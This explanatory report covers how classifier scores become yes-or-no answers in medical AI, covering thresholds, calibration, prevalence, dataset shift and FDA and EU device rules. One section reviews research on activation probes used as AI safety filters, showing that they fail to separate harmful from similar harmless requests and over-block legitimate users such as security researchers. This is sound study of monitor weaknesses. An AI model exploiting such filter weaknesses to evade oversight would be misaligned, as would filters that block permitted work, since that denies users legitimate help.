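A ranking with zero regret is the best possible for its population but may still be poor, so "good" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. If half the scans are too blurred for anyone to read, even the best classifier will make many mistakes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a scan labelled "bleed" usually shows one.

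In practice, people have to estimate the threshold from a sample of *n* labelled cases, which adds a second term to the limit:

√(32 × (2(ln 2*n* + 1) + ln(4/*δ*)) / *n*)

Here *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 labelled scans and *δ* at 5%, this term is 0.83. The average cost can't exceed 0.5 when the two errors are weighted equally, so the guarantee rules nothing out. It takes about 100,000 scans to reduce the term to 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that a good threshold can be chosen with enough labelled cases, but a hospital can't use it to certify a threshold and has to count the errors instead.

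Small samples worked much better in Narasimhan and Agarwal's experiments than the formula guarantees. They split a set of 4,601 emails into three parts, trained a ranking model for spam on the first and discarded that part. They used some of the second part to pick a threshold, and tested the result on the third. When they had few labelled emails, picking a threshold worked better than training a new classifier on the same emails. When they had many, the new classifier did better, because the ranking limited what any threshold could achieve. They got similar results for internet advertisements.

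### Fitting a threshold and a calibration curve

An invented sample of eight scans is enough to show both procedures.

| Score | 15 | 30 | 41 | 48 | 56 | 67 | 79 | 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True status | Clear | Clear | Bleed | Clear | Clear | Bleed | Bleed | Bleed |
| Calibrated probability | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To fit a threshold, the hospital sorts the scans by score and tries nine cutoffs, including one below the lowest score, one above the highest and one in each gap between scores. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cutoff is between 56 and 67, where the only error is the missed bleed at 41. If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff drops to between 30 and 41, because two false alarms are less bad than one miss. The answer for the scans at 41, 48 and 56 then changes from no to yes, even though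 the cases and their ranking are the same.

For the probabilities, Narasimhan and Agarwal use isotonic regression, which finds the curve that fits the labels best without ever falling as the score rises. The usual algorithm works as follows:

1. Write 100% under each scan that shows a bleed and 0% under each clear one.
2. Look for neighbours where the higher score has the lower percentage. Here, the scan at 41 has 100% and the scan at 48 has 0%.
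3. Replace both percentages with their average, 50%.
4. Repeat until no such neighbours remain. The scan at 56 has 0%, which is below 50%, so it joins the other two and all three get 33%.

The result also shows why calibration needs more than a few cases. Three bleeds at the top of the list produced a probability of 100%, and no hospital should report that figure on the basis of three cases.

### Same order, different answers

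The theorem assumes that the labelled cases come from the population where people will use the threshold. Suppose the vendor divides its scores by 100, so the hospital's threshold of 70 becomes 0.7, and the software doesn't cap scores at 1. A second hospital has a different scanner that raises every score by 0.2. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.90. But a scan that would have scored 0.55 at the first hospital scores 0.75 at the second and gets a positive answer.

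A threshold of 0.7 at the second hospital therefore flags the scans that a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged at the first. If 12 bleeds and 270 clear scans lie between those two scores, the results for 1,000 scans are:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bleeds flagged | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Clear scans flagged | 90 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 20% |

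The second hospital could restore the original results by raising the threshold to 0.9, but first it has to know about the shift, which the AUROC doesn't reveal. The rise in positive answers from 170 to 452 is a warning sign, but more patients might really be bleeding. Labelled scans from the second hospital would show whether they are.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography AI in breast screening services run by Britain's National Health Service. In a first test on 115,973 past mammograms from five services, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader (a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%) with nearly the same specificity. A trial deployment at 12 sites then revealed a shift in the data, and the threshold needed recalibration. Equipment can matter even within one screening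 programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each of three types of device cut flagged mammograms by nearly a third, although the AI alone still did worse than the programme's usual double reading.

Thresholds set on one dataset can still work on another. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries, with thresholds meant to keep omission errors at or below 15%. When the researchers reused thresholds on a different dataset, the error rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the remaining one. The thresholds were conservative enough to compensate for most of the difference between datasets, but they were inefficient on the new data, and the method's formal guarantee no longer applied.

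However, a good typical result can hide bad ones. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set a detector's threshold in one subject area and used it in another, for every pairing of 20 areas. The AUROC was at least 0.79 in all 380 pairings. The thresholds were meant to flag 5% of negative cases. They flagged a median of 7%, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of pairings.

### When the condition is rare

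Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a positive answer is less reliable where the condition is less common. Suppose both are 90% and a clinic tests 10,000 people.

| | 20% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive answers | 1,800 | 90 |
| People without the condition | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False positive answers | 800 | 990 |
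| Positive predictive value | 1,800 / 2,600 = 69% | 90 / 1,080 = 8% |

In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. At 1% prevalence, "this person has the condition" would be false for 11 of every 12 people who get a positive answer. To get back to 69% with the same sensitivity, the test would need a specificity of 99.6%. Yet the ranking is as good as before. A person with a positive answer is about 74 times as likely to have the condition as a person with a negative one, which is an excellent reason to examine that person first.

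Researchers often build test sets in which about half the cases are positive, because otherwise they would have to label a huge number of cases to find enough positives. In such a set, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 90%. A vendor that quotes this figure to a clinic with 1% prevalence overstates the reliability of a positive answer more than tenfold.

A change in prevalence can also make one model look better than another. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), positive cases were more common in the new population than in the training population. On diabetes data, with every model's threshold fixed at 0.5, the proposed method seemed to beat a rival by 0.089 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The advantage disappeared when the rival's threshold was also chosen on the training population.

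Tuberculosis programmes already treat the threshold as a local choice when they use software that scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, which compared 12 of these products in South Africa, reports that the World Health Organization advises against using one threshold score in all contexts. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes the threshold as a decision for the programme, because a lower one finds more patients but sends more people for confirmatory tests, and laboratories have limited capacity.

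Knowing the prevalence isn't enough if sensitivity and specificity change too. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who have had tuberculosis are more likely to get a false positive, and that disease without symptoms may be harder to see on an X-ray. A programme that screens healthy-looking villagers therefore can't take its sensitivity from a study of coughing patients and adjust only for prevalence.

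### Near-perfect rankings with unusable thresholds

Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, measured how badly a threshold can fail when it is applied to a different group of patients. Angelakis trained models to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue by gene activity. For each of three cancers, Angelakis used one group of patients to choose the genes, fit the model and set the threshold, then applied everything unchanged to two other groups. The nine groups contained 461 patients.

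| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Result at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, 5,796 genes | Third group | 0.989 | Called all 25 normal samples tumours |
| Pancreas, 19 genes | Third group | 0.897 | Found 3 of 45 tumours |
| Lung, 19 genes | Second group | 0.999 | Called 40 of 44 normal samples tumours |
| Lung, 19 genes | Third group | 0.996 | Found 26 of 27 tumours, with no false positives |

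The last two rows show the same model at the same threshold. Nobody could have predicted from the AUROCs that the threshold would fail in one group and work in the other. A second pancreatic model with a lower AUROC, 0.869, found 9 of the 45 tumours, so choosing the model with the higher AUROC would have meant missing more cancers.

Angelakis attributes such failures to shifts in the scores between groups, whose samples came from different laboratories and measuring platforms. The study deliberately did not correct for these differences. Doing so might have prevented some of the failures, but a laboratory would still need labelled samples to check whether the correction had worked.

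Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, found a less extreme version of the problem in a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays. They trained nine image classifiers to detect pneumonia and set the thresholds on 770 images held back from the training pool. On the collection's official test set of 618 images, the classifier with the highest AUROC (0.974) caught 99.6% of pneumonia cases but also flagged 37% of the healthy children.

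Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.787 across the classifiers. It would have been 0.870 if the researchers had improperly used the test labels to choose thresholds. Calibration hardly carried over either. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell only from 17.2 to 16.9 percentage points, and it grew in 9 of 26 runs.

The official test images differ from the training pool in a way the collection's records don't explain. A separate program could tell healthy children's X-rays in the test set from those in the training pool with an AUROC of 0.898. The 770 images came from the same pool as the training images, so checking the system on them couldn't reveal this difference. A hospital that sets its threshold on the vendor's own data likewise can't tell from that data whether its own images differ.

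Vangala and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no new labels. They assumed a prevalence for the test images and set the threshold so that the share of positive answers matched it. This raised balanced accuracy to 0.863 and closed 92% of the gap. The method depends on a reliable prevalence estimate, and they don't recommend it as a general rule. It also fixes the share of positive answers in advance, so a clinic that applied it weekly would flag the same share of children even in a week when none had pneumonia.

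### When local labels are not enough

Labelled cases from the new setting are not always enough to make a threshold work, as Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Agreement*. Their system helps the curators who maintain biomedical databases. Eight language models pick out phrases in research papers that may name a gene, disease or chemical, and a scoring model ranks these candidates for a curator to review. Cao and colleagues wanted a threshold at which 95% of the selected candidates would be correct.

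When the test documents came from the same datasets as the training documents, the AUROC was 0.910 and 93.9% of the selected candidates were correct. When the scoring model was trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four, the average AUROC was still 0.851, but the thresholds gave very different results across datasets. On one, the system selected only 5 candidates and missed nearly all the correct ones. On a dataset of gene names, it selected 280, of which 77.1% were correct.

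Cao and colleagues next reset the threshold using 25, 50 or 100 labelled documents from the new dataset. On a set of disease names, using 25 documents raised the share of correct candidates that the system found from 10% to 68%, although 92.4% of its selections were correct rather than the intended 95%. Resetting the threshold failed on the gene names. With 100 labelled documents, the system selected about 9 candidates on average, and only 54% of them were correct, with wide variation between repeats. The scoring model had seen no gene names in training, and very few candidates scored high enough to meet the target, so the threshold depended on a few labels. Cao and colleagues advise treating a 95% threshold set on other data as invalid when the new documents contain kinds of names absent from training.

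Sometimes the ranking itself gets worse on new patients. In *COMBIO*, Meirman, Rokach and colleagues (2026) built a formula that predicts deaths in hospital from four routine laboratory measurements. Its AUROC fell from 0.773 on patients from the original database to 0.698 on patients from another, which covers more than 200 American hospitals. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.05 to 0.69, so the high predicted risks were too high and the low ones too low. Recalibration can correct the slope but can't restore the lost discrimination.

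### The Entanglement Wall

The same distinction matters for AI safety filters. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Developers can use a probe to score how harmful a request looks and block requests that score above a threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether such probes can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, such as a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation.

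Schwarz built one probe for each of five open-weight language models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless requests. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose which layer of the model to read and to set the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests scored above it. On new requests of the same broad kind, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. They wrongly flagged at most 3 of 250 harmless requests from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous.

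The main test used 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in similar wording. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. With nothing changed, the AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

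The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores also depended on the topic. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 12 and its harmless partner 11, while a harmful request about locks scores 9 and its partner 8. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to block the harmful request about locks also blocks the harmless one about malware, so no single threshold gets all four right.

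Schwarz then tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result on the 70 pairs |
|---|---|
| Keep the probe, refit the threshold on matched pairs | Average of the two error rates was 23% to 33% on pairs not used for fitting |
| Train other kinds of classifier on the original broad data | Flagged 0% to 21% of harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of harmful ones |
| Train two other kinds of probe on a larger, more varied set of requests, and set thresholds there | Caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of harmless ones |
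| Train new classifiers on the labels of matched pairs (three models) | AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995; average of the two error rates was 4% to 11% on pairs not used for fitting |

Refitting the threshold left so much error because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped, whereas new training changed the scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of training and calibration more cleanly in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They trained probes to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Some probes were trained on unanswerable questions with their passages, and others on the same questions with the passages deleted. Both kinds were calibrated on the same labelled examples, but the first kind still ranked cases better. For one language model, its AUROC was 0.947, against 0.923 for the second kind. A calibration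 curve that always rises with the score can't change the order of the cases, so it can't make up for poor training data.

The new classifiers trained on matched pairs may rely on clues in the wording of the requests. Simple classifiers that saw only the words, and no activations, reached an AUROC of about 0.955 when trained on the matched labels, so the pairs still contain such clues. Probes trained on the 70 pairs reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs, but Schwarz produced those sets in a similar way.

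Schwarz uses the name "Entanglement Wall" only for probes that met every criterion set in advance, including a large loss of ranking ability and substantial error after refitting. Three of the five probes did, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. The false-flag rates don't predict those of a real chatbot, since most users don't send requests that closely resemble harmful ones. They matter most for people who do, such as security researchers and content moderators. XSTest barely detected the problem, although it is designed to catch filters that block too much.

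### The evidence each step needs

Before the hospital's software prints "bleed", someone has to supply what the ranking lacks. The work falls into five steps.

1. **Define the answer and its errors.** The hospital decides what counts as a bleed, who will confirm it, and how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.
2. **Collect local labelled cases.** They should come from the hospital's own scanners and patients, and include the clear scans that are easiest to mistake for bleeds. Schwarz's results show how much a test can miss without such cases.
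3. **Set the threshold and lock it.** The hospital uses some of the labelled scans for this and records the software version and scanner settings along with the threshold.
4. **Count the errors on fresh local cases.** If the hospital chose 70 because it gave the best results on its 1,000 test scans, those results are probably too flattering. It needs scans that played no part in the choice.
5. **Work out the positive predictive value at the local prevalence.** If the fresh cases include extra bleeds to make the count more precise, the hospital can't read this value directly from them and has to use the formula.

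Every error rate also needs an interval, because the counts come from a sample. Suppose fresh scans give the same figures as before, with 80 of 100 bleeds flagged and 810 of 900 clear scans left unflagged. The 95% intervals are about 71% to 87% for sensitivity and 88% to 92% for specificity. If 2% of the hospital's patients have a bleed, the positive predictive value is about 14%, with a range of roughly 11% to 18% when the ends of the two intervals are combined. Labelling more scans would narrow the range, but it wouldn't make "bleed" an accurate label at this threshold. The hospital could raise the threshold and accept more misses, or print "read first" and leave the diagnosis to the radiologist.

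## How do medical device rules tie an output to its evidence?

American law has a separate category for software that prioritizes scans for radiologists to read. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires different evidence for this software than for software that points out abnormalities or helps diagnose them. The category depends largely on what the maker says the software is for, so two companies could sell the same scoring model as different types of device.

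### Intended use

A device's intended use is the purpose for which its maker offers it. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, FDA can infer that purpose from the labelling, the advertising and the way the maker designs and sells the product. The indications for use give details such as which patients and images the device is for.

Most AI devices for radiology reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker compares its product with one already on sale, known as the predicate, and FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". If no suitable predicate exists, the maker can request a De Novo classification. FDA may then create a new class with "special controls", which list the tests and labelling that every later product in the class also needs. FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) explains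 that these controls must give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, so FDA judges the evidence against the maker's claim.

An FDA clearance covers only the stated uses, whatever else the model can do. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced a clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the software as a detection device, which finds suspected abnormalities and shows where they are. Even if the same model could also diagnose the abnormalities, DeepHealth would need a separate clearance to sell it for diagnosis.

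### Four classes of radiology software

The federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* define four classes of software that help clinicians find or assess disease in medical images.

| Class | What it may tell the user | Limits on its role | What testing must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (892.2080) | A time-sensitive exam is ready for review | May not point to a location or remove cases from the queue | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review |
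| Detection (892.2070) | These parts of the image may be abnormal | Not for triage or for recommending a diagnosis | Clinicians read images better with it |
| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Information about how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | The clinician makes the diagnosis | Clinicians read images better with it |
| Detection with diagnosis (892.2090) | A finding's presence, location and characteristics | Doesn't replace the clinician's full review | Clinicians detect or diagnose better with it; the software's own accuracy, including on location |

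All four classes also need tests of the software on its own. For the last three, the maker must show that the software improves clinicians' performance, often with a reader study that compares clinicians' accuracy in reading exams with and without the software. An accurate detector could fail such a study if radiologists ignored its marks or already saw everything it marked, while a mediocre one could pass if it caught the few lesions that radiologists tend to miss.

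Clearance for one class of device doesn't include other classes, even those that seem to make a weaker claim. Software cleared to mark suspicious spots, for example, isn't automatically cleared to flag whole exams for triage. The evidence for detection is about what radiologists notice once they open an exam, and it has no bearing on whether they open urgent exams sooner. A company that wants its software to do both has to support both claims.

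The rules also limit a claim's scope. Makers must test enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment. The labelling must describe the intended patients, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail. But the rules don't require the software to reject images from an untested scanner, and a warning in the labelling doesn't stop anyone from running it on them.

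The examples of suitable accuracy measures in the rules for the last three classes include sensitivity, specificity and predictive value, but not calibration. FDA could still ask for it, since these are only examples. Calibration would matter for any diagnostic device that shows a score doctors might read as a probability.

### What triage software may do

The triage class began with ContaCT, a Viz.ai product that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist. Viz.ai applied in September 2017, and FDA created the class in February 2018.

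Software in this class may notify clinicians that an exam needs prompt review, but it may not mark or highlight a location in the original image, so radiologists have to search the whole image themselves. It also may not remove a case from the reading queue. The usual way of reading exams remains the default for every case, so a patient whose bleed the software misses still gets a reading.

In this class, the hospital's head-scan software could print "Read this scan first." It couldn't print "There is blood along the left side of the skull," which directs the radiologist to a location, or "This scan shows a bleed," which states a diagnosis. The hospital also couldn't use the software to skip scans that scored below 10, however rarely those showed a bleed.

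The maker must show that the software provides effective triage, and FDA gives a shorter time to review as an example of a suitable result. AUROC alone can't show this, because it is the same whatever threshold the software uses to flag scans. Suppose 20 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the only scan with a bleed is last in line. That scan will wait 95 minutes. If the software flags it along with three others, and the radiologist reads flagged scans first, it will wait at most 15 minutes. If the threshold is so low that the software flags all 20, that scan will still wait 95 minutes.

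When FDA created the class, the risks it identified included that flags could delay care for other patients by moving their images down the list, and that clinicians could use the triage output for diagnosis. FDA addresses both risks with testing and labelling.

The rule for triage software limits what the software tells the radiologist and what happens next. It doesn't allow rankings and forbid categories, because a triage flag is already a yes-or-no decision. A false flag mostly makes other patients wait somewhat longer, and a missed case keeps its ordinary place in the queue. The maker can therefore justify a flag with much weaker evidence than a diagnosis would need, as long as the flag leads only to an earlier reading.

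### From 1,255 mammograms to one word

In March 2019, the FDA cleared cmTriage, which helps radiologists decide which screening mammograms to read first (FDA, 2019). Its maker, CureMetrix, used ContaCT as the predicate. ContaCT examines brain images, but both products are for triage rather than diagnosis. CureMetrix still had to provide performance data from mammograms.

CureMetrix tested the software on 1,255 past exams from several American sites. Of these, 400 had biopsy-confirmed cancer and 855 were normal, with two years of follow-up. The AUROC was 0.951, with a 95% interval of 0.937 to 0.964. FDA's *Product Classification* entry for this type of software gives an AUROC above 0.95 as the basis for effective triage, so in practice a measure of ranking can support that claim. CureMetrix's summary gives the average time for results to arrive, 3.35 minutes, but not how much sooner radiologists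 read the cancers.

The company compared the software's sensitivity and specificity with those of American radiologists in an earlier study. The software met its targets at a setting with 86.9% sensitivity and 88.5% specificity. At the default setting, sensitivity is 93%, but specificity is only 76.3%, below the lower benchmark of 82.6%. That is a reasonable tradeoff for triage, where a miss matters more than a false flag, but the results that met the targets don't apply to the default setting.

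About 32% of the test exams showed cancer, but CureMetrix assumes a rate of 0.5% in ordinary screening. Here is what the default setting would do with 20,000 screening exams at that lower rate.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" | 93 | 4,716 | 4,809 |
| Blank | 7 | 15,184 | 15,191 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The software would mark 24% of exams, and about one marked exam in 52 would show cancer. In the test set, which has extra cancer cases, about two in three marked exams would show cancer. Cancer is still about 42 times as common among marked exams as among unmarked ones, so the mark is a good reason to read an exam sooner.

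CureMetrix also confuses two figures in its summary. It reports that the software wrongly marks 16.1% of normal exams, but a specificity of 76.3% means the share is 23.7%. The 16.1% figure is the wrongly marked normal exams as a share of all exams in the test set, including those with cancer.

The hospital's image system adds a column to the radiologists' worklist that shows "Suspicious" for some exams and is blank for the rest. Labelling the rest "normal" would be a second claim that needs its own evidence. The software shows no score and doesn't mark the image. Radiologists can sort by the column if their system allows it, but they still have to read every exam.

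"Suspicious" is still a categorical word. Under the indications for use, nobody should rely on the mark to make or confirm a diagnosis, but the column doesn't include that warning. CureMetrix also notes that it doesn't control the features of the hospital's image system. The clearance therefore limits the software's output to one word but can't ensure that a radiologist reads it as "look at this one sooner".

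### Software that may state a result

In April 2018, two months after creating the triage class, FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that may state a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retina, and the software checks the images for diabetic retinopathy. It either reports more than mild retinopathy and recommends referral to an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and recommends another screening in 12 months.

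After a negative result from IDx-DR, a patient can go home without a specialist seeing the photographs, so the evidence for the software had to cover much more than the order of cases. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main study, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff with no previous experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. An independent reading centre graded each patient's eyes using wider photographs and a second type of scan, neither of which the software received.

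The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a usable reference grade. It gave none for the other 33 (3.9%) because their photographs weren't good enough.

| | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra higher-risk patients to find enough cases, and correcting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both corrected figures beat the targets set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the 95% interval for sensitivity extended below its target, to about 82%.

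This trial tested the product's intended claim with the staff who would use the product, in the kind of clinic where they would use it. The researchers also fixed the threshold in advance and counted how often the software gave no answer. Those are most of the steps a ranking needs before it can support a yes-or-no answer. The FDA authorised the software only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera.

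The positive predictive value still depends on the clinic. It was 73% in the trial but would be about 31% where only 5% of patients have more than mild retinopathy. The statement "more than mild retinopathy detected" would be wrong more often than right there, although the referral could still be worthwhile. Authorisation for a categorical claim thus depends partly on what happens to patients after a false positive, which in this case is an eye examination.

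### Lists of options and single answers

Some software that advises doctors isn't a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
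4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The hospital's head-scan software fails the first criterion, so changing "bleed" to "possible bleed" wouldn't exempt it. For software that works from patient records, FDA's interpretation of the third criterion matters.

In 2022, FDA took a strict view of which software counted as a device. Software could offer a list of options, even a prioritised one, but it counted as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output" (FDA's words, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). FDA also treated a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output. A program that listed five possible diagnoses in order could therefore avoid regulation, but one that gave a 12% risk of heart disease could not. This is roughly the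 difference between a ranking claim and a probability claim.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, says that this rule seemed to require developers to provide a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. Adding bad options makes the output more modest in form but no better supported by evidence.

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. In the later text, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software still fails the third criterion if it provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". But FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still a device in FDA's view. The guidance gives pairs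 of examples, including these:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements | FDA will continue to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
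| Suggests one diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when others are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or other signals |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |

In all the examples on the left, a health professional considers or reviews the output. The revision therefore relaxed the treatment of some single answers and risk scores, but kept the limits on images, signals and urgent decisions. FDA moved its restriction on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

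The new exception is hard to apply. Covington points out that FDA doesn't define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the consultancy Hardian Health warns developers not to read the exception as blanket permission for single outputs, since software that gives one recommendation when others would also be appropriate still fails the third criterion. Risk scores fit the wording awkwardly, because a 12% risk isn't an option a doctor chooses.

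Whether FDA applies device requirements to software now depends mostly on the software's inputs, the urgency of the decision and whether a professional can review the reasoning. For the fourth criterion, which covers that review, FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language. A doctor can compare a recommendation with the guideline it cites, but nobody can tell from one patient whether a stated risk of 12% is calibrated. If FDA isn't enforcing device requirements, it doesn't check the figure before sale. A probability claim based on patient records can therefore reach a doctor with less outside scrutiny than the word "Suspicious" on a mammogram worklist.

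### The attempt to skip premarket review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned FDA to exempt some products in all four radiology classes from 510(k) review. The company argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI helps with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. It blames regulation for the slow uptake.

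Under the proposal, a company that already had one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have sold further products of those kinds without FDA first checking the evidence for each one. The same exemption for triage software would have required an earlier triage clearance, because the special controls differ. Companies would still have had to meet the special controls, monitor their products after sale and limit sales to sites that trained their users.

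The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that a company's success with one product is weak evidence that its next will work, because a model for mammograms may not work on lung nodules and each new intended use introduces its own failure modes. It also noted that failures can be silent, because a device that misses a finding can still appear to be working normally.

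American College of Radiology (2026) reported similar worries among its members and proposed conditions in case FDA granted the petition. It warned that vague descriptions of a product's users had sometimes led to medical use beyond the intended one. It also suggested that if only people qualified to interpret images could use the software, FDA could accept evidence of the software's own accuracy instead of evidence that it improves clinicians' readings. That would simplify testing but remove the direct evidence for the claim that the software helps clinicians.

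FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026 after receiving more than 45 comments, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Most of the comments opposed the exemption, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. FDA replied that detection and diagnosis software are not interchangeable. Testing whether software finds lesions requires different methods from testing the score it gives a lesion the user has already selected.

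FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) application it eventually cleared under one product code for such software. Each hold was partly due to problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants had earlier clearances. This is fairly strong evidence that a company's good record doesn't ensure good evidence for its next claim, although FDA chose the example to support its own case.

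The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software unsafe or less effective. FDA disagreed, because a doctor who sees a mark on a mammogram often needs a biopsy to tell whether it is right. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency also concluded that it had no legal power to grant the exemption. It pointed companies towards predetermined change control plans, which let them make changes that FDA has agreed to in advance.

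### Misleading claims in the European Union

European law addresses misleading claims directly. Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) forbids makers and sellers to mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. Article 7 of the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (2017/746), which covers tests on samples such as blood, does the same. Both list four ways of misleading people:

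- attributing functions or properties to a device that it doesn't have
- creating a false impression about treatment or diagnosis
- failing to mention a likely risk of using the device as intended
- suggesting uses outside the intended purpose that the conformity assessment covered

The conformity assessment is the check that a device meets the regulation before it goes on sale, and for higher-risk devices an outside body takes part. The last item on the list is close to a claim limit because it ties what a company may suggest to what someone has assessed.

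Article 7 covers names, trademarks, pictures and signs as well as text. A company that sold triage software as "BleedFinder", with an advertisement showing an arrow pointing at a bleed, could break the rule even if everything it wrote were true. American law also forbids misleading labelling, as FDA reminded CureMetrix in its clearance letter, but the European text is more explicit about implied claims.

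Article 7 applies less clearly to what software displays once a hospital is using it. The article refers to labelling, instructions, advertising and the supply of devices, but doesn't mention sentences that a program generates about a patient. A regulator could treat a fixed on-screen label such as "bleed" as a statement about the device's function. That reading is harder to apply to a language model that writes a different sentence for every patient.

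### Outside the intended use

Intended use restricts companies much more than it restricts doctors. American doctors may generally use a legally sold device for a purpose outside its clearance, known as off-label use, and the regulation on intended use doesn't hold a company responsible merely because it knows that they do so. If radiologists begin to treat a blank cell in the cmTriage column as "normal" and spend less time on those exams, the blank cell in effect becomes a claim that nobody tested, even though CureMetrix hasn't changed any wording.

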